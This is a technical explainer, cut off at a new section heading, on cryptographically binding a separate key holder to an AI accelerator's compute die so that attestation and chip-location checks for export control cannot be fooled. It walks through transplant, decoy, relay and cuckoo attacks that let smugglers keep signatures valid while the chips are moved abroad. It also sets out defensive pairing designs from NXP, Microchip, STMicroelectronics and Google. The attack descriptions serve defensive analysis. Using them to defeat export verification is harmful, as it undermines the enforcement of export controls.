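# Cryptographically binding a separate key holder to a specific compute die

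## The chips involved and how a key can vouch for the wrong one

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the bulk arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Buyers, cloud customers and governments sometimes want to check remotely that a particular accelerator is genuine, runs approved firmware, or is still in the data centre named on its export paperwork. They usually do this using a secret key inside a chip, which the chip uses to sign replies to remote queries.

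A key can vouch for the wrong chip when the key sits in one chip and the computation happens in another, because someone can separate the two. The signatures then show that the chip with the key is present and working, but the other chip may be on a different continent. Binding prevents this because the remote party accepts the key holder's signature only if the key holder's own compute die took part in producing it.

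### The parts on the board

The compute die is the piece of silicon that does the accelerator's calculations. Its package sits on a circuit board with power regulators, flash memory chips that store firmware (the low-level software a chip loads when it starts) and, often, one or more security chips. The board goes into a server, which has its own central processor and management hardware. The private key meant to identify the accelerator could be in almost any of these parts.

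The simplest separate key holder is a secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and signs with them. Bank cards contain a similar chip. Its main appeal is that a manufacturer can add one to an existing board design with a few wires, but those wires are its only link to the accelerator.

A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a standard security chip that stores keys and boot measurements and signs reports of them. A measurement here is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a piece of software that comes out different if even one bit of the software changes. The TPM does not read the firmware itself. Software on the host computer sends it each hash *m*, and the TPM folds the hash into a register *R*:

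R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, and later software cannot wind it back. So the TPM protects the record well. It has no independent way to check that the entries describe the machine around it.

A root of trust is a component that the rest of a security design relies on without verifying. An external root of trust is a separate chip, which typically checks the firmware in flash before the main processor loads it. An integrated root of trust, which NVIDIA calls "internal", is in the same package as the compute die. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that administrators use to turn the machine on, read its temperatures and update its firmware. It has its own operating system and network port, and it often collects the other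 chips' reports and passes them on.

### One exchange, step by step

The verifier is the remote party that checks reports and decides whether to believe them. It relies mainly on digital signatures. A chip has a private key *sk*, which never leaves it, and a matching public key *pk*, which anyone may have. The chip computes a signature from a message and *sk*. Anyone with *pk* can check whether the signature matches the message, and nobody without *sk* can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

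That leaves the question of whose public key it is. The manufacturer settles it with a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a chip it made. A second certificate vouches for the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root key that the verifier has trusted from the start. This is a certificate chain. The verifier also needs protection against recordings, since a signature that was good last year is still good today. For that it sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and insists on seeing it inside the signed message. A whole exchange runs like this:

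1. The verifier draws a nonce *n* and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip gathers its measurements *m* and computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, n ‖ m).
3. The chip returns *m*, σ and its certificate chain.
4. The verifier follows the chain up to the root, tests σ against *pk* and *n*, and compares *m* with a list of approved values.

The signed reply is an attestation: a report of a device's identity and state, made for a remote verifier.

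Two standards recur in nearly every design. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages for an exchange like the one above. A requester and a responder agree on a version and algorithms, then the requester fetches the certificate chain and asks for measurements signed together with a nonce. The two can also agree on a shared key and open an encrypted session. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a session on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. NVIDIA's driver, running in a protected virtual machine that the host computer cannot read, negotiates a master key with an SPDM responder inside the GPU. Both sides use it to derive all the keys that protect traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. SPDM authenticates the responder, so if the responder is a security chip next to the GPU, SPDM has authenticated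 that chip and not the GPU.

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, specifies how a chip derives its keys. The manufacturer builds a random secret into the chip. At each start, code that cannot be changed uses a one-way function to combine this secret with a hash of the first firmware the chip will run, then blocks access to the secret until the next reset. The chip derives its keys from the result, and each layer of firmware can repeat the step for the layer above. Tampered firmware yields different keys, which no longer match the manufacturer's certificates. DICE ties a key to one chip and its firmware, but it does not tie that chip to its neighbour.

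### Where the keys sit in NVIDIA's products

The GB200 NVLink switch system is a current example of keys spread over several chips. Its switch trays connect the GPUs in a rack to one another and carry no GPUs themselves. According to NVIDIA's attestation documentation for the system, an identity key may be in an external root of trust, an internal root of trust or a TPM, depending on which part is attesting. The documentation lists five signers for the switch tray, all of which use SHA-384 for hashing and ECDSA P-384 for signatures.

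| Key holder | What the signed report covers | Form of the report |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust for the BMC | BMC firmware image | SPDM 1.1 |
| External root of trust for the FPGA, a reprogrammable logic chip | The FPGA's configuration file | SPDM 1.1 |
| External root of trust for the tray's central processor | Start-up firmware (UEFI) | SPDM 1.1 |
| External root of trust for the NVSwitch chip | Switch firmware image | SPDM 1.1 |
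| TPM on the processor module | Operating system bootloaders and some start-up settings | Signed TPM quote |

No internal root of trust appears among the five. The middle column lists software. Each component with an external root of trust has two flash memories for its firmware image, and the root of trust reports on the contents of both, along with its own firmware. As NVIDIA describes them, these reports include no measurement of the switch silicon. The company also states that only the attesting parts can reach their private keys. That protects against someone copying a key, but not against someone physically moving the part that holds it to other hardware.

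The same documentation describes a command that requests a report from an external root of trust. The command takes an optional 256-bit nonce, and if the caller leaves it out, the BMC generates one. A remote verifier who accepts the resulting report has to rely on the BMC for assurance that the report is new.

GPUs are different, at least in the generation with the most public information. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked about the H100, the main chip of the company's Hopper generation: *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The answers describe a chain of four parts. The first is an external root of trust, a separate chip that only some boards have. It authenticates and loads the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which also has a built-in boot program that checks the same firmware again. The other three parts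 are small controllers on the H100 die: the FSP, followed by the GPU System Processor (GSP) and a security processor called SEC2.

The user then asked whether the external chip signs the GPU's attestation report. The reply was no; an isolated partition on the GSP signs it. The external chip controls the flash memory and its updates, and acts as a separate SPDM responder that attests to itself and to the flash. A Hopper board with an external root of trust can therefore produce two kinds of report, each signed by a different chip.

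Accounts differ on which on-die processor makes the GPU's report. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents assign this role to SEC2, while an NVIDIA presentation assigns it to the FSP. They could not determine which is correct because the GPU's side of the implementation is closed. The disagreement matters little here because every candidate is on the die. According to the patents, the manufacturer burns a unique identity key into fuses in the silicon, and the key that signs reports derives from identities embedded there.

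A GPU that signs its report with a key on its own die does not have the transplant problem for that key, because moving the GPU also moves the key. Keys held in external roots of trust, TPMs, BMCs and add-on security modules do have the problem. One board can carry both kinds of key, so asking whether an accelerator "supports attestation" means little without also asking which key signed the report.

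### The transplant

Suppose an exporter sells an accelerator whose identity key sits in a secure element on the board. Before shipping, the exporter records the public key and the approved site. For some months, the verifier sends nonces and receives valid replies. Then the owner takes the secure element off the board, keeps it powered at the approved site, attaches a decoy in place of the accelerator, and ships the accelerator to a country where it could not legally go.

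When the next nonce arrives, the secure element signs it as before. The certificate chain still leads to the manufacturer's root because the secure element is genuine, and the nonce is fresh. The measurements match the approved list if the decoy supplies the right ones. Every signature verifies, and the verifier wrongly concludes that the accelerator is in place.

The verifier's checks all work correctly, but none of their inputs is something only the compute die could have supplied. The inputs are *pk*, *n*, *m* and σ, and σ depends on the secure element's private key and the message. Adding a serial number to the certificate does not fix this, because it only records which accelerator the manufacturer originally meant the key for. Timing the replies does not fix it either, because a prompt reply shows only that the key holder is nearby. That is true in this scenario, so the timing makes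 the wrong conclusion look better supported.

How good a decoy has to be depends on what the key holder needs from the chip it is connected to. A secure element that only signs what it receives may need only a power supply and a network connection. An external root of trust that measures flash memory needs the flash, which can stay with it when the compute die is removed. A TPM needs software that sends it the expected hashes. Where the TPM or BMC is on the server's main board and the accelerator is on a removable module, the two can be separated without desoldering anything, by pulling the module out.

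Separating the accelerator from its external root of trust creates two problems for the attacker. On a Hopper board, the root of trust loads the first firmware the GPU runs, so an accelerator shipped without it would presumably need a substitute. The accelerator also can no longer attest with the key left behind, but this matters only if someone at the destination asks for an attestation, which a smuggler's customer is unlikely to do.

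It is easy to see why products built for data protection paid this scenario little attention. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for the H100, the attacker may have physical access and may pull the GPU out of the server, but such a removal generally counts as mere denial of service. For a cloud customer with secret data that is sensible, as a missing GPU leaks nothing. For an export authority the missing GPU is the whole offence. (The nearest thing in the older security literature is the cuckoo attack, in which the user of a compromised machine ends up talking to a genuine security chip in a different one.)

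### Why location checks have made this urgent

A misplaced key does most harm in location checks, which both NVIDIA and the US Congress are now moving towards making routine. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University judges in *Tracking AI Chips* that large-scale smuggling undermines American export controls, and treats location verification as a key proposal for enforcing them. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out GPUs, to run its free monitoring tool Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers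 100K GPUs* (2026). According to NVIDIA's documentation, a software agent on the server collects measurements signed on each GPU and sends them, daily or on demand, to an NVIDIA service that compares them with reference values. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, while the older Hopper chips get only monitoring. How the tool establishes location is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server telemetry and communication delays, and Voltgrid News cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles as the best achievable accuracy. Delays measured at the server locate the server, so they locate the GPU only as reliably as the measurement is tied to the GPU's own signature.

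The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 in the House, S. 1705 in the Senate) would legally require checks of this kind. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports that allows "reliable verification" of illegal diversion. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware, something physical or periodic inspections. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, recalls NVIDIA representatives privately agreeing that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Semafor reported that the White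 House has also opposed the Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that this was the last approval the sponsors needed from lawmakers and that the text of the package was due within days. As of 4 December the Act was not yet law. The committee's definition is broad enough to include a security chip added to the board, and the Commerce Department would have to decide whether a signature from such a chip reliably verifies anything other than the chip itself.

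## What a binding has to prove

After a transplant, the key holder's signature is still valid but is no longer evidence about the compute die. Judging whether a design prevents this requires an exact statement of what the verifier may conclude from a signature, because a design can satisfy a looser, similar-sounding statement and still allow the attack.

### The definition and three weaker properties

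Protocol researchers define such properties with correspondence assertions, which state that one event can happen only if another has happened before it. Sethi, Peltonen and Aura (2019), in *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping*, give a standard example: if Alice accepts a session key for talking to Bob, both must earlier have declared that they wanted one. Binding fits the same form. For a key holder K, its paired die D and a nonce *n*:

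Accept(K, n) → TookPart(D, n)

Whenever the verifier accepts the key holder K's reply to a random challenge *n*, the compute die D must have computed something from *n*, and the reply must have depended on the result. Because *n* is random, D cannot have done this work in advance. It is not enough for D to be wired to K or to draw power on the same board.

A binding has to identify a particular die, but a physical object cannot itself be sent as bits or fed into a cryptographic function. Sethi and colleagues encountered this problem in Bluetooth pairing, where the user identifies two devices by seeing and touching them. A real design therefore tests a stand-in for the die, such as a secret stored in it or a measurable quirk of its circuits, and the binding is only as good as the link between the stand-in and the silicon.

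Small differences in how a security property is worded can change the result of a formal analysis. An earlier analysis had concluded that Bluetooth pairing by six-digit codes respects the user's intention. Sethi and colleagues required the user's decision to pair two particular devices to come before the pairing, and their model checker then found five kinds of attack in which the wrong devices end up paired. They conclude that even strong authentication fails unless each end knows which identity to expect. For accelerators, somebody therefore has to record which die belongs to K before any binding can work.

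The weakest property that people mistake for binding is that the key holder is genuine, which is all the manufacturer's certificate establishes. *simTPM* (Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel, 2019) notes that a user can tell that a genuine TPM is answering, but not whether it is the intended one.

A key holder may also have been installed with the die at some point. A certificate listing both serial numbers records this, but it was issued too early to show that the die computed on a nonce drawn seconds ago.

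The scheme that comes closest to binding without achieving it requires a die to take part but accepts any genuine die of the right model. Suppose an owner has 100 accelerators, each with its own secure element, and ships 99 of the accelerators abroad but keeps all the secure elements. The remaining accelerator can then supply the die's part of the check for each of the 100 secure elements in turn.

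Confidential computing, which runs programs in hardware-isolated areas that the machine's operator cannot read, has a similar weakness. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a "mix-and-match" attack, in which the attacker runs the protected program on one machine and forwards all TPM requests to an honest cloud server elsewhere. Both resulting reports are authentic, but they describe different computers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) covers a version in which the attacker combines an authentic report from a machine within reach with the certificate chain that a reputable organisation publishes for its own machines.

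### Parno's cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno's 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* analyses the problem for ordinary PCs. In his example, a user named Alice wants to check her PC before she types secrets into it, so she queries its TPM from a small device she trusts, such as a phone. Malware on the PC forwards her queries to a TPM in a machine the attacker controls. That TPM has a valid manufacturer's certificate and reports clean software, so Alice trusts her PC and the malware collects her secrets. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

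Parno then modelled the situation in predicate logic, a notation for exact statements about particular people and things. The central statement is On(t, c), which means that TPM *t* is inside computer *c*. Six axioms describe how trust works:

1. If a person whom the user trusts vouches for a computer's physical security, the computer is physically secure.
2. A TPM inside a computer that is not physically secure is untrustworthy.
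3. A TPM inside a physically secure computer is trustworthy.
4. A computer with a trustworthy TPM inside it is trustworthy, because the TPM's reports reveal what software it runs.
5. A computer with an untrustworthy TPM inside it is untrustworthy.
6. If a computer reports that a certain TPM is inside it, that TPM is inside it.

Five assumptions describe the attack. Alice trusts herself. She vouches for the physical security of her computer, C. The attacker's machine, M, contains a TPM, here called T. M is not physically secure. Malware on C makes it report that T is inside C. Parno's proof takes twelve lines, which reduce to five steps:

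1. Alice trusts herself and vouches for C, so C is physically secure (axiom 1).
2. C reports that T is inside it, so T is inside C (axiom 6).
3. T is inside a physically secure computer, so T is trustworthy (axiom 3), and therefore C is trustworthy (axiom 4).
4. T is inside M, which is not physically secure, so T is untrustworthy (axiom 2).
5. T is inside C and untrustworthy, so C is untrustworthy (axiom 5).

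C cannot be both trustworthy and untrustworthy. Each verdict on C needs the claim that T is inside C, and the only support for that claim is axiom 6, which lets a computer determine by its own report which TPM it contains. Without axiom 6, neither verdict follows. (The model has no rule against one TPM being inside two computers at once. With such a rule, the contradiction would appear as soon as step 2 met the fact that T is inside M.)

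Parno considers other ways to resolve the contradiction before concluding that the axiom is at fault. Alice cannot assume that C has no malware, because she is using the TPM to find out whether it does. Disconnecting C from the network so that the malware cannot reach T also fails, because the attacker physically possesses T and can extract its private key. Malware that carries the key, the certificate and a list of approved measurements can then imitate T perfectly without a connection. The axioms do not mention a network, so removing it does not remove the contradiction.

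Simply deleting axiom 6 would leave no way to establish that any TPM is inside any computer. Parno therefore offers two replacements:

HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c)

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

Under the first rule, the evidence is a secure hardwired channel from the user to the machine's TPM. Under the second, it is a trusted person's statement about which TPM the machine contains.

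Parno judges that a dedicated socket wired straight to the TPM would be the most secure form of the hardwired channel, but it would need a new connector and industry-wide cooperation. Existing sockets do not work because a USB device has to wait for the host to address it, and a FireWire device reaches the TPM through memory addresses that malware can remap. A special button that starts trusted code would also need new hardware, and it would protect only users who press it before plugging in their checking device.

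The trusted statement could be a barcode on the case that encodes a hash of the machine's identity, but an attacker can cover or replace the barcode, and the phone that reads it must be free of malware. A printed string of letters and digits needs no camera, but the user has to type it correctly. The machine's start-up firmware could display the TPM's identity after a reboot, though many motherboards of the time did not protect that firmware from tampering. A third party could also certify which TPM is in which machine. Parno objects that this party would first have to solve the original problem of finding out, and that the certificate would have to describe the machine clearly enough that the user could not confuse it with another. Parno prefers the printed string among the options that manufacturers might plausibly adopt, but the paper leaves a fully satisfactory solution as an open question.

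Later designs have used the trusted statement. *SGXIO* (2017) applies it to Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a program in a protected area called an enclave. Whoever assembles the system gives the enclave the key for checking signatures from that system's TPM, and the enclave rejects reports from any other TPM.

### When the owner is the adversary

Alice owns her PC and wants accurate information about it. The threat is software, probably controlled remotely, and she can honestly vouch that nobody has opened the case. In chip tracking, however, the person with physical control of the machine may want the verifier to reach a false conclusion.

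In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing export-controlled GPUs to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction, and large numbers of them went on to China. The indictment alleges that the conspirators prepared thousands of non-working replicas to show the server manufacturer's auditors, and later tried to use some of them to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly moved serial-number labels onto the replicas. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case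 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another defendant, Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges. A removable serial-number label has the same defect as axiom 6, because the inspector's only evidence of what the object is comes from the object itself.

A hostile owner causes several problems for Parno's model. Axiom 1 requires a trusted person to vouch for the machine's physical security, and there is none on site. Under Axiom 2, every key holder in the building is then untrustworthy. To use a key holder at all, a designer has to replace Axiom 2 with the assumption that the chip protects its private key even from someone who has it on a workbench. Secure elements are designed to do this, with varying success. TPMs are less likely to, since the specification at the time of Parno's paper provided for protection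 only against software attacks.

On(t, c) also does not specify when it holds. That hardly matters for Alice, because she would notice if someone took her PC apart. But a smuggler can leave the statement true on the day of export and make it false a month later.

Parno's hardwired channel assumes that the user can walk up to the machine and plug something in, but an export authority is usually thousands of kilometres away, and the owner can alter the wiring. The trusted statement works better here than it did for Alice. A manufacturer knows which chips it put on a board, so Parno's objection that the third party would first have to find this out mostly doesn't apply. But the manufacturer's statement covers only the day of assembly, so something else has to show that the parts are still together.

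Recent work on attestation mostly assumes that this part of the problem does not arise. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) defines an "Execution Environment Binding", which requires evidence to come from the machine that received the request. Two enclaves prove that they share a machine by deriving the same key from its processor. The researchers verified the protocol with an automated prover, but they explicitly exclude an attacker who physically moves the TPM to another machine. Rezabek and colleagues go further and treat the data centre as a trusted party, arguing that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering. An export authority cannot assume that, because the data centre's operator is one of the parties it suspects.

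### Five test cases

In each case below, the verifier has accepted a reply from the key holder and concluded that the accelerator with this identity is at its registered site and able to compute. The table names each case and shows whether the binding held, meaning that the paired die took part, and, separately, whether the verifier's conclusion is true.

| Case | Situation | Does the binding hold? | Is the conclusion true? |
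|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The key holder is at the site with a decoy; the die is abroad and silent | No | No |
| Distant die | The key holder is at the site; the die is abroad and answers over a network | Yes | No |
| Copied secret | The key holder is at the site with a decoy that contains the die's secret; the die is abroad | No | No |
| Joint move | The key holder and the die are abroad together | Yes | No |
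| Dead die | Both parts are at the site; the die's security block answers, but its compute units no longer work | Yes | Only the part about location |

Any working binding prevents the decoy case, a plain transplant. If the verifier accepts the transplant, the design has no binding, even if its certificates list the parts as belonging together.

In the distant-die attack, the attacker leaves the key holder in place and relays its challenges to the real accelerator elsewhere. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) studies a close relative of this attack, in which an adversary replaces a genuine computer with an impostor that forwards challenges to it over a fast link. The paired die computes on the fresh nonce, as the definition requires, so the binding holds even when the die is on another continent. Only a check that the two parts are close together can expose this. The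 smuggler must keep the diverted accelerator connected and answering for as long as the checks continue, unlike in the decoy case, where the accelerator can disappear for good.

A decoy with a copy of the die's secret computes the same answers as the die, so no cryptographic test can tell them apart. Parno's offline malware works the same way, using an extracted key to imitate a TPM. A secret-based design therefore proves only that something with the die's secret took part. That amounts to binding only while the secret exists in one place, so the design's strength depends on how hard it is to extract the secret from the die.

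In the joint move, the owner ships the whole board. The right die still takes part, next to the right key holder, and every statement about identity is true. The verifier's conclusion is wrong because it includes a claim about location that no signature supported. This is the easiest of the four diversions because nobody has to take anything apart, and a better binding would not prevent it.

Proving the die's location requires evidence beyond the binding. If a measurement shows that the key holder is within a distance R of the registered site, and a proximity check shows that the die is within a distance r of the key holder, then the die is within R + r of the site. The binding shows that it is the right die. Measuring the key holder's location is enough to detect that both have been moved together, but it cannot by itself reveal that the die is thousands of kilometres from the key holder.

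A die may still be able to prove its identity when it can no longer do useful computation. Accelerators contain small security processors that can keep working when the large arithmetic units fail, and the definition requires only that the die take part. This may be enough for an export authority, because a broken accelerator at its registered site has not been smuggled. It would mislead someone counting working computing capacity, who would need the die's contribution to come from the compute units themselves.

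### simTPM, a TPM designed to move

Most computers never needed an explicit link between the TPM and the machine it reports on, because the TPM was soldered in place. Chakraborty and colleagues deliberately gave up that protection by building a TPM on a phone's SIM card, so that users could move their keys between phones. They then had to restore the link by other means.

On a phone, the chain of measurements begins with permanent start-up code, the root of trust for measurement. An attacker who puts the SIM card into a different device can supply any sequence of measurements, and the card will sign a report of a healthy phone. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the card must authenticate the start-up code that supplies the first measurement and carry out commands only for the phone whose measurements it has stored.

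The main proposal uses the phone's trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the main processor that has exclusive access to a device-specific key certified by the phone's manufacturer. The card and the isolated area open an encrypted channel, and the card ignores any measurements or requests for attestation or data release that arrive outside that channel.

If the card in this proposal accepts only one particular device key, only the intended phone can use the card, which is binding in the full sense. If it accepts any key that the manufacturer has certified, it verifies only that it is in some genuine phone with an intact start-up process. Under this weaker property, one accelerator could pass the check for 100 secure elements.

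The channel also has two drawbacks. Software that breaks into the isolated area could steal the device key and impersonate the phone, which is the same problem as with a copied secret. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest limiting the damage with temporary session keys, agreed during start-up before untrusted code runs. The isolated area also becomes available late in start-up, so earlier code has to save its measurements and hand them over afterwards.

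Their alternative is to time the phone's answers, because a nearby device can reply sooner than a distant one. On their test board, the start-up code took between 563 and 894 microseconds to sign a challenge. A limit of 721 microseconds would accept 83% of honest answers, so the card would run 30 rounds and require 14 answers to arrive in time. But signing time varies too much for the delay to be a good measure of distance. The limit leaves an attacker up to 158 microseconds to relay a message, and the researchers accept that a relay over an ordinary network could succeed.

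The most instructive case for accelerators is when the user buys a new phone. If the user has tied data to the old phone's identity, the card won't release it on the new one. A TPM 2.0 feature called TPM_Authorize solves this by letting someone sign a statement that another device identity is also acceptable. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the signer could be the user, the mobile carrier or the user's employer. Letting the user sign makes sense on a phone, because the keys are there for the user's benefit. But if the owner of a tracked accelerator had the same power, they could approve a decoy, and the key holder would then be correctly bound to the decoy instead of the accelerator.

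## A secret shared between the key holder and the die

The simplest way to make a key holder's signature depend on one die is to give the two chips a secret that no other chip has. The key holder then signs only when the connected chip proves that it has the secret. Makers of phones, industrial devices and set-top boxes already pair chips this way, so some of the ways it can fail are known.

### Pairing and signing, step by step

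The proof uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a chip computes from a message and a secret key. Another chip with the same key can check the tag by recomputing it. An attacker without the key can only guess, and each guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. Because both sides need the same key, a MAC suits two chips on one board. It would suit a remote verifier less well, because the verifier would have to store a copy of every accelerator's key.

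Pairing happens once, usually in the factory:

1. One of the chips, or a machine on the production line, generates a random secret *S*.
2. The factory stores *S* in both the key holder and the die.
3. The factory locks both copies so that nobody can read or replace them.
4. A trial challenge confirms that the two copies match.

For each attestation, the key holder draws a nonce *q* of its own in addition to the verifier's nonce *n*. With *m* for the die's measurements and *sk* for the key holder's private key, the exchange runs as follows:

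1. The verifier sends *n* to the key holder.
2. The key holder sends *n* and *q* to the die.
3. The die computes tag = MAC(S, n ‖ q ‖ m) and returns *m* and the tag.
4. The key holder computes the same MAC from its own copy of *S*. If the result differs from the tag, the key holder stops.
5. If the two match, the key holder computes σ = Sign(sk, n ‖ m) and returns σ and *m*.
6. The verifier checks σ against the public key and *n*, and compares *m* with its approved values.

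The exchange meets the definition of binding because the die must compute a tag from *n* before a signature can exist. The second nonce, *q*, matters more for other commands than for signing, because a recorded tag fits only an old *n*, and the verifier would reject a signature on an old *n* anyway. A command to delete a key contains no nonce from the verifier, so without *q* an attacker could record the command and send it again later.

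Commercial chips usually save time by opening a session. The two chips exchange nonces once, derive temporary keys from *S* and the nonces, and attach a MAC to every command that follows. If each MAC also covers the previous one, an attacker on the wires cannot insert, drop or reorder commands unnoticed. A session gives the same binding as the longer exchange, as long as the command to sign *n* carries one of these MACs.

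The verifier never sees *S* or the tag, and σ looks the same whether or not the key holder carried out step 4. So the verifier also needs the manufacturer's assurance that this key holder cannot use *sk* without checking the die first.

### The key holder has to do the refusing

Many pairings check in the opposite direction, with the processor challenging the security chip to make sure nobody has swapped it for a counterfeit or altered its replies. This protects a device's owner against an attacker with access to the board. It does not help against a transplant, because the key holder left at the approved site keeps signing for whatever is attached to it. The die could detect that its key holder is missing, but the die is abroad and the verifier is not communicating with it.

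A manufacturer could make the die compute only while its key holder answers its challenges. That would be a real obstacle for a smuggler, but it would not change what the key holder's signature proves. The smuggler could leave the key holder at the approved site, where it would keep signing for the verifier, and have it answer the die's challenges over a network. The accelerator would then work abroad while the verifier kept receiving valid attestations.

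### Four existing designs

NXP sells the SE05x family of secure elements for connected devices. *Binding a host device to EdgeLock SE05x* (2020) describes an option that restricts an SE05x chip's services to one host processor, with security levels that depend on what protection the host can offer. The binding uses SCP03, a standard secure-channel protocol. According to an NXP presentation, each side stores three 128-bit keys, the two sides authenticate each other, and most uses do not require the channel.

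The last point matters for transplants. According to the guidelines in NXP's *SE050* (2021), anyone connected to the chip can use it without authentication by default, and the default policy for a new key lets any user sign with it. A device maker can instead require the channel for the whole chip, or create a key that only an authenticated user can sign with. Nobody can change a key's policy after the key is created, so a later owner of the device cannot relax the rule for that key. An SE05x therefore provides a binding only if the manufacturer configures it to.

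The feature in Microchip's *I/O Protection Key* shows the problem with direction. The host processor obtains a random 32-byte key, saves it in its internal flash memory, writes it into a slot in the secure element and permanently locks the slot. Four of the secure element's commands can then use the key to encrypt some parameters and authenticate some replies. These commands verify a signature, agree on a key with another party, check firmware at start-up and derive a key. In each case the host needs protection against an attacker who could read or change the exchange, for example by changing the reply "invalid signature" to "valid signature". The command that makes signatures is not one of the four, so this feature alone would not stop the secure element from signing for a decoy.

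In both designs, *S* has to reach two chips without anyone at the factory learning it. Microchip requires the pairing to take place at the customer's production facility, where the key presumably crosses the board unencrypted because the chips do not yet share one. Pilozzi (2022), in *Method and apparatus for cryptographically aligning and binding a secure element*, a patent belonging to STMicroelectronics, addresses the case in which different companies make the chips and a third assembles them somewhere insecure. One version works like this:

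1. At the first site, the secure element receives the shared secret, called the host key, and also an encrypted copy of it.
2. At the second site, the host's firmware receives the secret needed to decrypt that copy.
3. At the assembly site, the host reads the encrypted copy, decrypts it and stores the result.

Someone recording the signals on the wires at the assembly site sees only the encrypted copy. In another version, the host calculates the host key from its own private key and the secure element's public key. Neither version requires the assembly site to have a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that generates and stores keys.

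The encrypted version has a drawback for identifying one particular die. In one set of claims, the host's firmware contains a disguised master key, which the host can use with any secure element's serial number to work out that element's decryption key. A host can delete the master key after pairing, but a second host that still has it could read the same encrypted copy and obtain the same host key. To prevent this, the secure element would have to withdraw the copy after its first pairing.

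Google's Pixel phones come closest to an accelerator, because their host is a large processor with a small isolated security core. Google pairs the core with a separate security chip at the factory, and the two communicate using authenticated encryption. The security chip stores apps' keys and limits how fast anyone can guess the passcode. Communication with the chip is too slow for encrypting the phone's storage, but attestation needs it only occasionally.

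| Design | Where the host keeps its copy | Would the key holder refuse to sign for a decoy? |
|---|---|---|
| NXP SE05x | In the host's memory, with protection that depends on the host | Yes, if the device maker requires authentication for signing |
| Microchip I/O protection key | Flash memory inside the host | No, because the feature does not cover signing |
| STMicroelectronics patent | A key slot in the host, which the host fills at assembly | Yes, if signing requires the host key |
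| Google Pixel | In the processor's secure core | Yes, for any command that requires the channel |

In all these designs, "host" means whichever chip shares the secret. On an accelerator board, the easiest chip to connect to a secure element may be the BMC. Pairing the two would prove that the BMC took part, but the compute die would be as easy to replace as before. To bind the die, its own security processor has to hold *S* and compute the tag.

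### Where the die keeps its copy

A microcontroller can store *S* in its internal flash memory, as Microchip's design does. Large processors generally have no flash on the die, because the most advanced manufacturing processes do not support it, so an accelerator must store the secret elsewhere.

One option is to store the secret in fuses, which a factory writes once by permanently changing tiny structures in the silicon. The secret then stays with the die and survives without power. STMicroelectronics offers a procedure for writing a customer's secrets into a processor's fuses at a contract manufacturer that the customer does not trust. Since nobody can rewrite a fuse, the die needs spare fuses if a repair shop may later have to replace the key holder.

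The die can also encrypt *S* and keep the result in memory that is easier to rewrite. STMicroelectronics' *Secure Storage for STM32H5* describes a microcontroller that encrypts stored secrets with keys derived from the chip itself. An accelerator could encrypt *S* in the same way and store it in the flash chip beside it. If someone copied the flash to another board, the die there would derive a different key and could not decrypt the contents. The owner could still erase the flash, but the key holder would then refuse to sign, and the verifier would notice.

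A third possibility avoids storing *S* in the die at all. The die calculates it when needed from a permanent secret *F* and the key holder's serial number:

S = KDF(F, serial number)

KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that turns one secret into many unrelated-looking keys. *F* could come from fuses or from a PUF, a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation. During pairing, the die calculates *S* and sends it to the key holder. NVIDIA's patents describe an identity key in the H100's fuses, so such chips might support this method without new silicon if their firmware has suitable access to the fused secret.

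### Pay television's experience with pairing

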